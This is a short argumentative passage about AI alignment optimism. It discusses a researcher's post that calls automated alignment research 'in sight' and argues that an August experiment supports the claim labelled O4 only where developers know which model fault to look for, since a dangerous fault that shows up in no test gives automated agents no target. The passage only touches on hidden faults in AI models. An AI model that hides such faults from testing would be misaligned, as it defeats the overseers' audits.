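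A hopeful Anthropic researcher still titled a post *Alignment is not solved*. The post describes a human-level automated alignment researcher as "in sight", partly because Claude already writes almost all of the team's research code. That may be so, but even a reader who trusts Anthropic completely should count the August experiment as support for O4 only where developers know which fault to look for. If a dangerous fault doesn't show up in any test, the agents have no target to work toward. The optimist then needs O2 to be true, which the experiment didn't test.
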